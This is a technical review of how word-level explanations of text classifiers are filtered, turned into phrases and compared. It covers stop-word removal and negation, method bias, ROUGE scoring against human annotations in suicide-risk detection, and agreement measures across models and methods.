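The clearest argument against filtering is that it removes negation. "No thoughts of suicide" and "thoughts of suicide" in clinical notes both become "thoughts, suicide". Kshirsagar and colleagues mention earlier work by Gkotsis and colleagues on deciding whether a health record affirmed or negated a mention of suicide. A list of content words would be useless for explaining that classifier's decisions.

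Pronouns can matter just as much. In one of Kshirsagar and colleagues' examples, the human annotation is "kill myself", and removing the words on NLTK's stop-word list would leave only "kill". A responder could then mistake a risk of suicide for a threat against someone else. Psychologists have also linked frequent use of "I" and "me" to depression, and absolutist words such as "always", "never" and "nothing" are more common in online forums about depression and suicidal thoughts. A classifier may well learn these patterns, and leaving such words out of an explanation would then misrepresent how it works.

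In legal text, the important function words are often modal verbs. Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues trained a classifier to find sentences that impose a rule on a specific person or body (*Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation*, 2025). They collected about 600,000 candidate sentences by keeping only those with "shall" or "must". Dropping "not" from "shall not" would turn a prohibition into a duty.

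However, whether "shall" explains a particular prediction depends on the data. All the candidate sentences contain "shall" or "must", so these words do little to separate the two classes. For example, "It shall apply from 23 November 2016" contains "shall" but imposes no rule. Brandsma and colleagues ran LIME on 300 sentences and collected the top three words from each one the classifier had labelled correctly. Of the 25 words that most often indicated a rule, 15 were verbs describing the required action. If the data had included sentences without modal verbs, "shall" would probably have been a much stronger cue.

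"Than" is another word that most stop lists discard. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) used a classifier that predicts from medical reports how a treatment affected an outcome. They retrained it with an extra objective that pulls attention towards words chosen by a keyword-extraction algorithm. The explanations then gave more weight to words such as "than", which is useful for this task because it occurs in phrases such as "higher than". The explanations also seemed more faithful, since deleting words in order of attention changed the label after 14% of the tokens on average, compared with 25% for the ordinary classifier. The comparison is between two different classifiers, so it doesn't prove that "than" caused the improvement, but it shows that more faithful lists need not have fewer function words.

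### A real cue or a habit of the method

The method may also cause a function word to rank highly. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) applied six methods to the same DistilBERT classifier. It had been trained on 549,361 sentence pairs from the e-SNLI data set to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Human annotators had marked about four important words per pair, so Kamp and colleagues took each method's top four tokens for each of 9,842 test pairs.

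The methods fell into two groups. Integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients while moving from a blank input to the real one, selected stop words about 40% of the time and punctuation about 10%. Gradient × input and integrated gradients × input also selected punctuation about 10% of the time. LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient selected kinds of words closer to those that people marked. Differences were significant in 25 of the 36 statistical comparisons between the groups and in none within them.

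The classifier was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences. In nearly every pair, both sentences end in a full stop, so the full stops are very unlikely to reveal the label. Kamp and colleagues suggest that some methods find roughly the right place in the sentence but not the exact word.

Their results for short noun phrases fit this idea. They looked at two-word phrases of an article and a noun, such as "the ships", in which several methods had selected at least one word. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 phrases. In 899 of these, gradient × input selected the article. A stop list would replace the article with a word from elsewhere in the text, even though gradient × input had found the same phrase as the plain gradient.

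The model matters too, since Lai and colleagues found that different classifiers favor different parts of speech. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tried to separate the effects of the method, the model and the training run by using data that contained no pattern to learn. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens with a random label. One data set mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed commas and full stops, and the last contained punctuation marks.

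The researchers trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times on each data set, using 8,000 training texts, and recorded the token that each of six explanation methods ranked highest in each of 1,000 test texts. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance. If the explanation methods were unbiased, every type of token and every position should have ranked highest about equally often. The researchers measured departures from this even distribution with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

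| Comparison | Source of the difference |
|---|---|
| Ten training runs, same model and method | The training run |
| All ten runs together against an even spread | The model and method combined |
| One method against the other five, same model | The method |

All three sources had some effect. The plain gradient had the most unusual position preferences in five of the six combinations of model and data set. For ModernBERT on commas and full stops, it strongly favored the start of the text, with a distance of 0.66 from an even spread. In the same test, integrated gradients had a distance of only 0.16 but preferred full stops to commas.

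These preferences depended on the model. On the data with "table", "the" and full stops, the tokens chosen by the plain gradient were 0.30 from an even spread for ModernBERT and 0.04 for BERT. Averaged over the methods, ModernBERT had stronger word preferences on all three data sets, while BERT had stronger position preferences on two and the two tied on the third. Two training runs of the same model typically differed by 0.2 to 0.25.

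One objection is that a classifier trained on random labels may still react to its input. If its output depends slightly on the number of full stops, a method that ranks a full stop first is faithful to the model. Comparing methods on the same model partly answers this objection, because methods with different top tokens can't all have ranked the most influential token first. But it doesn't show which method is wrong.

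Kamp and colleagues also ran a test with real sentences about topics such as climate change and traffic. In each text, either all three sentences stated a cause and effect or none did, and the classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.98. To check whether a sentence's position affected the explanations, the researchers put each set of three sentences in all six possible orders. Explanations for BERT were slightly biased towards the last sentence, especially for texts without causal statements.

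For BERT, LIME mostly selected causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence". For ModernBERT, integrated gradients selected a mix of causal verbs, articles, punctuation and topic words such as "climate". The methods chose more function words and punctuation when the text contained no causal statement, presumably because there was no cue to find. Explanations of "not in crisis" predictions may have the same problem. Keeping only content words would fill these explanations with ordinary nouns and verbs, making them look more informative than they are.

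Several checks can help decide whether a high-ranking function word is a real cue:

- Delete or replace the word and see whether the prediction changes.
- Apply a method of a different type to the same model.
- Retrain the model a few times and see whether the word still ranks highly.
- Train a copy of the model on shuffled labels. If "the" ranks just as highly there, its position probably reflects a habit of the method or model.

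### Selecting phrases instead of filtering

A program can report the whole phrase "the waiter" instead of dropping "the". Kamp and colleagues (2024) used a parser to divide sentences into short, non-overlapping phrases, or spans, and counted a span as selected if it contained at least one selected token. The average text had 24.4 tokens and 15.3 spans.

To compare two methods, they gave a token a value of 1 if both methods selected it and 0.5 if only one did, then averaged these values. Complete disagreement therefore scores 0.5. If one method selects "rude", "not" and "waiter" in the invented review, and the other selects "rude", "not" and the "the" before "waiter", their token agreement is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75. Their span agreement is 1 because "the" and "waiter" belong to the same phrase.

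Agreement averaged 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on spans across all pairs of methods. Random selections scored 0.54 and 0.57, so the improvement over chance looked larger for spans (0.12) than for tokens (0.07). However, the random selections used four tokens per text, while the methods often selected more, which makes chance agreement more likely.

The same paper later makes a fairer comparison by shuffling each method's scores within each text and measuring how well the original and shuffled selections agree. This agreement averages about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans, which leaves an improvement over chance of only about 0.03 in both cases. The figures do not show that methods agree better on spans once chance is taken into account. Spans are still useful to readers, since "the waiter" is easier to understand than "the".

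The lists varied in length because Kamp and colleagues let the scores determine k for each text, an approach they call dynamic k. A token is selected if its score is higher than those of its immediate neighbors and above the average for the text. The signed weights for the invented review, in order, are:

| the | food | was | not | good | and | the | waiter | was | rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
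| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

"Not", "waiter" and "rude" score higher than their neighbors and above the average of 0.21, so k is 3. Kamp and colleagues recommend averaging only the positive scores instead. That raises the threshold to 0.63 and leaves "not" and "rude", which is arguably the best short list for this review.

On e-SNLI, the original threshold selected between 4.5 and 7.3 tokens per text, depending on the method. Integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed with other methods no better than with their own shuffled scores. The new threshold selected between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens, closer to the four that people marked, and all six methods beat their shuffled versions.

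Dynamic k can also lose a negation. The absolute score of "good" (1.6) is higher than that of its neighbor "not" (0.9), so the rule selects "good" and drops "not". Reporting the span "not good" would solve this if the parser keeps the two words together. If it groups "was not" and leaves "good" as a separate span, the explanation is still misleading.

### Comparing explanations with and without a filter

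Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) came close to testing filtering directly in *TT-XAI*. Their classifier uses hospital discharge summaries of kidney-stone patients, often more than 6,000 tokens long, to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. They compared ordinary LIME with a version that deletes only extracted keywords and medical terms. They then removed the top words step by step and measured the area under the curve of the remaining probability, where a lower value means the words mattered more. They report that the filtered version gave more faithful explanations.

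Filtering the words before LIME deletes any can therefore help with long texts, but removing function words may not be the reason. LIME's scores are unreliable when there are thousands of words to test, so any much shorter list of candidates might have helped. A run with the same number of randomly chosen candidates would show whether the choice of words matters. Miok and colleagues also trained a classifier on the keywords alone and found that it predicted better than one trained on the full notes. Because the filtering happened before training, explanations of that classifier describe a different model from the one trained on the full notes.

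A cleaner test of filtering after ranking would keep everything except the filter the same:

1. Choose the model, the ranking method, k and the stop list before looking at any explanations. Include enough texts with negations to analyse them separately.
2. Score all the words in each text once, and use the same scores for every list. For LIME, average the scores over several runs so that random variation doesn't look like an effect of the filter.
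3. Make three lists of k words from each ranking: one without a filter, one with the full stop list and one with a stop list that spares negations, pronouns and any other function words that matter for the task.
4. Delete each list from the text and record how far the label's probability falls. Count deleted tokens as well as distinct words, since deleting "the" may remove many tokens at once.
5. Show the lists to different groups of people and ask them to predict the classifier's label. Record how often they are right and how often they can't decide.
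6. Report the results for all texts, for texts where the filter changed the list and for texts with negations.

For a logistic regression with word-presence features, step 4 has a known answer. Filtering cannot increase the effect, because no other k words can lower the log-odds more than the k with the largest positive weights. The test is more informative for attention and LIME, which may rank a function word too highly, in which case the filtered list could have the larger effect.

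The separate results in step 6 matter because an overall average can hide large losses in a small share of texts. If a filter changes the list in only 10% of texts but reduces the effect of deletion by 0.20 in each of them, the average loss across all texts is 0.02. That would look negligible even if the filter had removed "not" from the list in most of the affected texts.

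## Turning selected words into a phrase and scoring it against human annotations

Even when the selected words are well chosen, as in "rude, not, waiter", the reader has to guess how they fit together. Kshirsagar and colleagues wrote a program that builds a phrase from the text around the selected words, then scored its phrases against ones that people had marked. They used the same program with logistic-regression coefficients, attention and LIME, so they could compare the three methods on one task.

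### The crisis posts

Koko, an anonymous support network that people use through chatbots on services such as Facebook and Tumblr, supplied about 106,000 posts. At least three crowdworkers had judged whether the writer of each post was in crisis, which covered suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and physical abuse. Agreement was above 95%, and about 20% of the posts were labeled as crisis posts.

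These labels don't show which words reveal the crisis. Marking a phrase takes much longer than answering yes or no, so the researchers trained their models without marked phrases and used them only for testing. In each of the 200 crisis posts in the 1,242-post test set, they marked the phrase or clause that most strongly justified the label.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
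| Recurrent network with attention | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Best recurrent network (no attention) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Logistic regression missed about 94 of the 200 crisis posts (47%), and the network with attention missed about 62. Kshirsagar and colleagues don't say whether they scored phrases for the missed posts. If they did, many of the phrases support a crisis label that the model never gave. If they didn't, the two models' phrase scores come from different posts. The network with attention also raised about 24 false alarms. These posts have no human phrase to compare with, so the scores don't cover the phrases a responder would see for them.

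### From seeds to a phrase

The program relies on a dependency parse, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. Only the root, usually the main verb, has no head. In "It contained a broken lamp", the root is "contained"; "It" and "lamp" depend on "contained", and "a" and "broken" depend on "lamp". A word's subtree is the word plus every word that depends on it, directly or indirectly, so the subtree of "lamp" is "a broken lamp".

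Given the k explanation seeds, the program takes four steps:

1. Count the seeds in each sentence and keep the sentence with the most.
2. Parse that sentence and find the seed closest to the root.
3. If this seed is neither a verb nor the root, move up to its head.
4. Return the subtree of the word reached.

The links in these parses never cross, so the result is always an unbroken stretch of text.

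An invented complaint reads, "The parcel arrived on Tuesday. It contained a broken lamp." Most people would probably mark "a broken lamp" as the reason for calling it a complaint. The table shows what the program returns for three lists of seeds.

| Seeds | Seeds per sentence (parcel, lamp) | Path up the tree | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken | 0, 1 | broken → lamp | a broken lamp |
| broken, lamp, arrived | 1, 2 | lamp → contained | It contained a broken lamp |
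| broken, the, on | 2, 1 | on → arrived | The parcel arrived on Tuesday |

With the seeds "broken", "the" and "on", the two function words outnumber the only informative word, and the resulting phrase has nothing to do with the complaint. Dropping function words before choosing the seeds would prevent this, but the study does not test such a filter. Another remedy would be to add up the seeds' scores in each sentence instead of counting seeds, because counting gives "on" as much weight as "broken" even if the score of "on" is a twentieth as large.

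Adding a sensible seed can also make the phrase worse. "Lamp" sits closer to the root than "broken", so adding it makes the program return the whole sentence. Larger values of k therefore tend to give longer phrases. Kshirsagar and colleagues don't report their value of k, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly or tell how much of the extra text in their phrases comes from this effect.

Very short sentences are also at a disadvantage, because a one-word sentence can hold only one seed and is never chosen over a sentence with two. One post in the study ended with the single word "Suicide", which was also the human explanation. Both versions based on logistic regression instead returned "me to be a perfect child", from a remark about the writer's parents.

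### Measuring overlap with ROUGE

ROUGE is a family of measures that researchers designed for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words. Precision is the shared number divided by the number in the program's phrase, recall is the shared number divided by the number in the human phrase, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

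Suppose the human phrase is "a broken lamp" and the program returns "It contained a broken lamp". The program's phrase includes all three words of the human phrase, so ROUGE-1 recall is 1. Precision is 3/5 and F1 is 0.75. For ROUGE-2, the program's phrase has four word pairs, including both pairs in the human phrase. Precision is 2/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. "The parcel arrived on Tuesday" would score 0 on both measures. A one-word human phrase has no word pairs, so no answer can score above 0 on ROUGE-2 for a post like the one above.

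The table gives the average scores in the crisis study.

| Model and method | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, coefficients | 0.358 | 0.590 | 0.396 | 0.289 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 0.409 | 0.610 | 0.432 | 0.311 |
| Network, attention | 0.360 | 0.605 | 0.406 | 0.309 |
| Network, LIME | 0.492 | 0.745 | 0.536 | 0.413 |

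The network with LIME scores 10.4 points higher than the next best combination on ROUGE-1 and 10.2 points higher on ROUGE-2. The paper's text gives the ROUGE-1 margin as 12 points, which does not match its table. Recall is well above precision in every row because the phrases tend to be longer than the human-annotated ones. LIME took up to a minute per text.

### Separating the model from the method

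The comparisons in the table are easiest to interpret when either the model or the method stays fixed. With LIME, replacing logistic regression with the network raises ROUGE-1 F1 by 10.4 points. For the network, replacing attention with LIME raises it by 13.0 points, while for logistic regression, replacing coefficients with LIME raises it by 3.6 points. Coefficients and attention differ by 1.0 point, but that comparison changes both the model and the method, so the difference could result from larger effects that partly cancel out.

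The network may therefore have relied on more of the words that people mark than the logistic regression did, which LIME showed but attention mostly did not. Kshirsagar and colleagues similarly suggest that LIME outperforms attention because it measures a word's influence on the prediction directly, while attention does so only indirectly. But better detection doesn't always produce better phrases. They also ran LIME on a recurrent network without attention and got nearly identical ROUGE scores, although their best network without attention was better at detecting crisis.

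In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne et al. (2019) found the same ranking of LIME and attention without building phrases from the selected words. They compared the words selected to explain a recurrent network's predictions on e-SNLI sentence pairs with the words people highlighted in the first sentence (the premise) and the second (the hypothesis).

| Method | F1, premise | F1, hypothesis | Seconds per pair |
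|---|---|---|---|
| Attention above a threshold | 19.6 | 39.9 | 0.01 |
| Attention with extra training penalties | 22.2 | 57.8 | not given |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 | 10 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Network trained on human highlights | 55.7 | 65.4 | 0.02 |

LIME did nearly as well as a network trained on human highlights. Plain attention did worse than selecting every word, which has an F1 of about 31 on premises and 52 on hypotheses, calculated from the precision that Thorne and colleagues report. The extra penalties helped a lot on hypotheses. One of them pushed attention onto fewer words, while the penalty in the crisis study did the opposite, so neither direction can be relied on to make attention match human choices in general.

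Kshirsagar and colleagues report no significance tests for the crisis study, but a rough check is possible if all 200 posts count. LIME's 3.6-point gain over the coefficients would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the difference between the two methods' scores on a post had a standard deviation below about 0.26. For the 10.4-point lead of the network with LIME, the limit is about 0.75. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the methods sometimes return the same phrase, so a standard deviation of 0.75 would be extraordinarily large, but 0.26 would not. The network's lead with LIME is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, while LIME's small gain on the logistic regression could easily be.

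### Why LIME might beat the coefficients of a linear model

If that small gain is real, it needs an explanation, because LIME's coefficients for a linear model should be roughly proportional to each word's weight times its value. Kshirsagar and colleagues attribute the gain to LIME's focus on the individual example, but the weights of the words in a text already show how a linear model scored that text.

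One possible cause is feature scaling. The researchers say they trained their linear model on word counts. Ranking by coefficient ignores those counts, whereas LIME's scores reflect them. LIME would therefore rank a crisis word higher when the writer repeats it, but it would also rank "I" and "my" higher, so the net effect could be to raise or lower ROUGE.

The two lists may also differ because LIME's words are ranked by absolute weight, while the coefficients may have been ranked by signed weight. In that case, words that are strong evidence against a crisis could appear in LIME's list but not in the other, and the seeds would differ even though both methods had measured the same thing.

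Punctuation is a less obvious possible explanation for LIME's lead. By default, LIME's software splits a text into words at spaces and punctuation, so a full stop can never become a seed. The researchers' tokenizer, spaCy, treats punctuation marks as tokens. If the logistic regression had features for them, an exclamation mark with a large weight could take a place on the coefficient list but not on LIME's. Part of LIME's lead over both the coefficients and attention would then come from the accidental exclusion of punctuation.

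Random noise in LIME's deletions normally makes a ranking worse, so it is unlikely to explain a higher average, though it could produce a small gain in a single run. Comparing the seed words before building phrases from them would show which of these causes was responsible.

The phrases can't do this because the program obscures the differences between seeds. In one post, all four combinations returned "to kill myself" where the human phrase was "kill myself", though they may have selected quite different words elsewhere in the post. In other cases, a single extra seed can make the program choose another sentence and lower the score from 1 to 0. The study also has no baseline with randomly chosen seeds, so it's unclear how much of each score comes from the parser alone.

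ROUGE mainly measures plausibility. The table is evidence that LIME gave more plausible phrases than attention, but it provides little evidence about which of the two better described the network.

### Evidence for suicide risk since 2024

Language models can now return a whole phrase when asked for evidence, without seeds or a parser. The annual workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych) made this the subject of its 2024 shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same data. In *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task*, Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2024) report that teams received posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, along with the low, moderate or high risk level that experts had assigned to each writer. The teams had to highlight the passages that supported this level. Two graduate students in clinical psychology had marked the reference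 passages in 162 posts by 125 people, and the teams saw only one worked example.

The main measure was recall based on BERTScore, which compares a language model's word vectors and so credits similar wording as well as exact matches. For each passage the annotators highlighted, the organisers took its similarity to the closest passage from the system, then averaged these similarities. The best entry scored 0.944. A weighted version reduced the score when a system highlighted more text than the annotators had.

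The methods of 2017 held up surprisingly well. Sandu, Mihailescu and Nisioi (2024), in *Cheap Ways of Extracting Clinical Markers from Texts*, trained a logistic regression on sequences of two to four words from just 186 posts. They scored each sequence in a post as

score = weight × (value in this post − average value over all posts)

and then widened the top sequences into passages. They compared two ways of doing so with passages from a prompted language model.

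| Source of the passages | Recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, up to 14 words on each side | 0.921 | 0.513 |
| Logistic regression, whole sentences | 0.939 | 0.390 |
| Language model | 0.935 | 0.553 |
| Language model, duplicates kept | 0.941 | 0.398 |

Whole sentences selected with the logistic regression ranked third in the competition on recall. The full pipeline, including training and a simple summary, took under 60 seconds for all 125 people, while the language model took 3.5 hours on the same computer.

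This result is weaker evidence for coefficients than it appears. Sandu and colleagues admit that the classifier performed poorly, and they criticise recall as a measure because longer or duplicate passages raise it while giving an expert more to read. An entry that used attention weights from the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues also shows this trade-off. It came twelfth of 15 on recall, with 0.886, but had the highest weighted recall of all the listed entries, 0.784.

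*Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in what the organisers counted as evidence. Teams had to find passages that revealed adaptive or maladaptive states of mind, such as coping well or feeling worthless, with no overall risk label to support. There were 343 annotated posts for training and 94 for testing. The best recall was 0.64, from a team that gave a language model instructions and worked examples. A plain prompt to a model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.36 when the prompt included one post and 0.50 when it also included the four posts before it.

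The fall from 0.944 to 0.64 doesn't mean that systems got worse, because the task was harder and Tseriotou and colleagues rescaled BERTScore so that unrelated texts score around zero. One entry scored −0.03. They preferred recall to precision because annotators had marked only the most telling passage for each element of a state of mind, so a system could lose precision by finding another good passage. Systems generally did better on maladaptive states than on adaptive ones (0.68 against 0.59 for the winner).

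In 2026, CLPsych moved away from quoted passages. *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams labelled the elements of each state of mind, detected moments of change and summarised them. Scoring by overlap with a human text remained a problem. In *DreamerNLplus*, Zhyrko, Lal and colleagues (2026) describe entering summaries generated by fixed rules. These contradicted the human summaries less than any others in the paper's comparison, but ranked last overall because of low ROUGE and BERTScore results.

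### Predicting the risk and quoting the evidence together

Another 2026 competition is closer to the crisis study because systems must both predict the label and support it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup*, arguing that clinicians can't easily trust a risk prediction without seeing the evidence. The training set has 1,635 Reddit posts, each labeled with one of four risk levels, and 1,833 marked phrases. Annotators marked no phrase in 36% of the posts, so a system must also learn when to return nothing.

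The scoring rule is more lenient about phrase boundaries than ROUGE. A phrase matches a human phrase if either contains the other and the longer has at most three times as many tokens as the shorter. Both "It contained a broken lamp" and "lamp" would count as full matches for "a broken lamp". Each phrase can match only once, which removes the reward for duplicates that Sandu and colleagues complained about.

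Entrants have found several ways to get exact quotations:

- Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, trained five versions of a 72-billion-parameter language model to copy the shortest passages that justify the risk level. They kept a phrase only if at least two versions produced it, which cut the average from 1.52 phrases per post to 1.15.
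- Li, Li and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, had a program list candidate passages from the post and a language model score each one. Adding a calibration step raised phrase F1 from 0.749 to 0.761, mainly by dropping redundant phrases.
- Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Prediction*, generated candidates around words related to suicide and trained a smaller model to accept or reject them. Their F1, averaged over posts, was 0.761.

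The public leaderboard combines risk and phrase scores, so it doesn't show the phrase F1 of Feng and colleagues' final system. If the system's risk F1 matched the 0.84 from their cross-validation, its phrase F1 would be about 0.77, similar to the others'.

Hu and colleagues' result deserves some caution. Their system returns no evidence whenever it predicts the lowest risk level. Before splitting the data, they removed 23 posts in which annotators had marked evidence at that level, so the rule was never tested on the posts where it would have failed. They also corrected errors in 28 human annotations, which paraphrased the post or didn't match its wording.

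### How quoted evidence differs from seeds

A seed comes from scoring the words of a text for a particular trained classifier, whereas a quotation is new output from a model asked for evidence, and the quoted words may not have led to the label. In CLPsych 2024 they could not have, because experts had assigned the risk levels years earlier. Chim and colleagues state that the task supports no claims about explaining suicide risk.

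A seed is always a word in the text, but a language model asked to quote a passage sometimes invents one or corrects the writer's typing errors. Most teams in 2024 therefore matched the output against the original post, and two used a formal grammar to restrict what the model could write. Li, Li and Gao choose from a list of candidate passages, which rules out invented text.

Exact copying ensures that the phrases appear in the post, but not that they caused the prediction. Li, Li and Gao claim "verbatim grounding, not causal faithfulness" for their system, since the part that predicts the risk still reads the whole post. The 2026 systems were also trained on human phrases, so a high phrase F1 shows that they imitate annotators well. The models in the crisis study were trained without marked phrases, so their overlap of 0.536 is more informative about the classifier than the newer systems'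 0.76, even though the newer phrases are probably more useful to a reader.

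## Comparing rankings across methods and model families

In the earlier examples, a logistic regression's coefficients and a network's attention weights both select "rude", "good" and "not" from the review "the food was not good and the waiter was rude", provided the coefficient list ignores signs. A signed list has "waiter" instead of "good". Small choices like this can change a comparison as much as the choice of method. Coefficients and attention weights also come from different models, so any difference between their rankings may be due to the models, the methods or both.

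### Making the rankings comparable

BERT splits less common words into pieces and most older models don't, so the first step is to convert every method's scores to the same units of text. Lai and colleagues match tokens by their character positions and add up the scores of the pieces that make up a word. If a piece straddles two words, they divide its score in proportion to the number of its characters in each. For example, if one program's token covers characters 2 to 5 and another's pieces cover 2 to 3 and 4 to 6, the token gets all of the first piece's score and two thirds of the second's.

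Comparing rankings also requires a rule for scoring repeated words. "Was" occurs twice in the invented review, and by default LIME gives it one score while attention gives it two. With two scores, a word can take up two places on a short list. In *DMDIntel* (2026), a comparison of explanations for small language models, one method's top tokens for a negative sentence include "use" twice. Lai and colleagues average a word's attention over its occurrences, so common words don't score higher just because they are repeated.

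Attention weights are never negative, so comparing them with another method's scores means using the absolute values of those scores. This can hide a serious conflict, because two methods may both rank "good" second even though one scores it as evidence for the label and the other as evidence against it. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) measures how much a method's ranking changes when it explains a different label. The two rankings were almost identical on every data set for raw attention and attention rollout, but nearly unrelated for several methods that combine attention with gradients. A ranking by attention alone therefore can't show which words support "negative" and which support "positive".

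Finally, both lists need the same number of words, k. LIME usually returns scores for only a limited number of words, which makes full rankings hard to compare. The best k depends on the length of the text. For medical abstracts, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) chose 20 in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*. With 5 or 10, a few dominant terms made the results erratic, and with 50 or 100, the lists filled up with stop words.

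### Measuring agreement

Jaccard similarity is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two top-five sets that share three words contain seven different words in total, so their Jaccard score is 3/7 = 0.43. This score is hard to interpret without a random baseline for texts with the same number of distinct words. Random sets of five from a text with 20 distinct words average about 0.15, so 0.43 is well above chance. The invented review has only eight distinct words, so two random sets of five must share at least two of them. They average 0.47, so 0.43 is slightly below chance for that review.

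*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines further measures for top-k lists. The table shows some of them for the absolute list "rude, good, not" and the signed list "rude, not, waiter".

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | words on both lists / words on either | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Feature agreement | words on both lists / k | 2/3 = 0.67 |
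| Rank agreement | words in the same position on both lists / k | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Sign agreement counts only shared words that have the same sign in both explanations, and signed rank agreement requires the same position as well.

Rank agreement is very strict. If one method returns the words a, b, c, d, e and another returns x, a, b, c, d, the lists share four of their five words, in the same order, but their rank agreement is 0 because each shared word is one place lower in the second list.

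Kendall's τ compares the order of every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The absolute ranking of four words is "rude, good, not, waiter", and the signed ranking is "rude, not, waiter, good". Of the six pairs, four have the same order in both rankings and two are reversed, so τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.33 means the rankings agree on two thirds of the pairs, while a τ of 0 means they agree on half, as unrelated rankings would on average.

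In a long text, most pairs consist of two unimportant words. Suppose two methods rank the same three words at the top of a 40-word text, in the same order, but their rankings of the other 37 are unrelated. The average τ is only 0.15, although a reader shown only the top three words would see no difference. For short explanations, top-k measures are closer to what readers see.

### The crossed design

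A crossed design separates the effect of the model from that of the method by applying every method to every model it can run on. LIME runs on both the logistic regression and the network, so it can connect coefficients with attention in three steps:

1. Compare coefficients with LIME on the logistic regression. Only the method changes.
2. Compare LIME on the logistic regression with LIME on the network. Only the model changes.
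3. Compare LIME with attention on the network. Again, only the method changes.

The crisis study had these four combinations but compared them through phrases and human annotations, not through the words themselves.

The effect of changing the method can also depend on the model, so a result from one model may not hold for another. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues this for medical images, citing a study in which one highlighting method gave the most repeatable results on one network but performed differently on another.

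Networks that differ only in their random starting point can rely on different words too. A good crossed design includes several training runs of each network and several runs of LIME. Without them, researchers can't tell whether a difference between two model families is larger than the difference between two training runs of the same model.

### Four models, three methods and three tasks

Lai and colleagues carried out the best-known crossed comparison for text in 2019. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), XGBoost (a model built from many decision trees), an LSTM with attention and BERT on three tasks. Two were classifying sentiment, in 12,000 Yelp reviews and in single sentences from the film-review collection SST. The third was telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by crowdworkers. The table gives the average text length and each model's accuracy in percent.

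| Task | Tokens per text | SVM | XGBoost | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 134.6 | 92.3 | 88.8 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| SST | 20.0 | 80.8 | 75.9 | 82.6 | 92.2 |
| Fake reviews | 163.7 | 86.3 | 83.4 | 88.4 | 90.9 |

For each model, they compared built-in scores, LIME and SHAP. The built-in scores were the SVM's absolute coefficients, the average reduction in XGBoost's training loss from splitting on a word, and attention weights for the two networks. For BERT, they averaged the attention weights across the 12 heads of the last layer. They measured the Jaccard similarity between sets of top-ranked words, using up to ten words per set, or up to five on SST.

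With every method, the words selected for the SVM and XGBoost were more similar to each other than either set was to the words selected for the neural networks. On SST, the top one or two words from XGBoost's built-in scores and the LSTM's attention overlapped less than randomly chosen words would.

LIME made the models look more alike than the built-in scores did. Lai and colleagues explain that LIME depends only on a model's predictions, not on how the model reaches them. LIME was also the only one of the three methods that worked the same way on every model. The built-in scores measure different things in different models, and the researchers used separate versions of SHAP for linear models, trees and networks. Some of the differences between models under these two methods may therefore come from the methods themselves.

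Their lists for the burrito review show both patterns. The similarities below come from comparing the ten words on each list. Random lists from this review would have an average similarity of about 0.10.

| Models compared | Built-in scores | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| SVM and LSTM | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| SVM and BERT | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 0.05 | 0.25 |
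| LSTM and BERT | 0.33 | 0.25 |

LIME raises the similarity for every pair of models except the two neural networks, whose built-in scores both come from attention. Within the same model, the similarity between built-in scores and LIME is 0.82 for XGBoost, 0.33 for the SVM and the LSTM, and 0.05 for BERT. One review is weak evidence, but on average, methods also agree less on neural networks than on the older models. The lowest agreement for the LSTM was between LIME and SHAP, which Lai and colleagues had expected to be similar because both treat a prediction as a sum of word effects.

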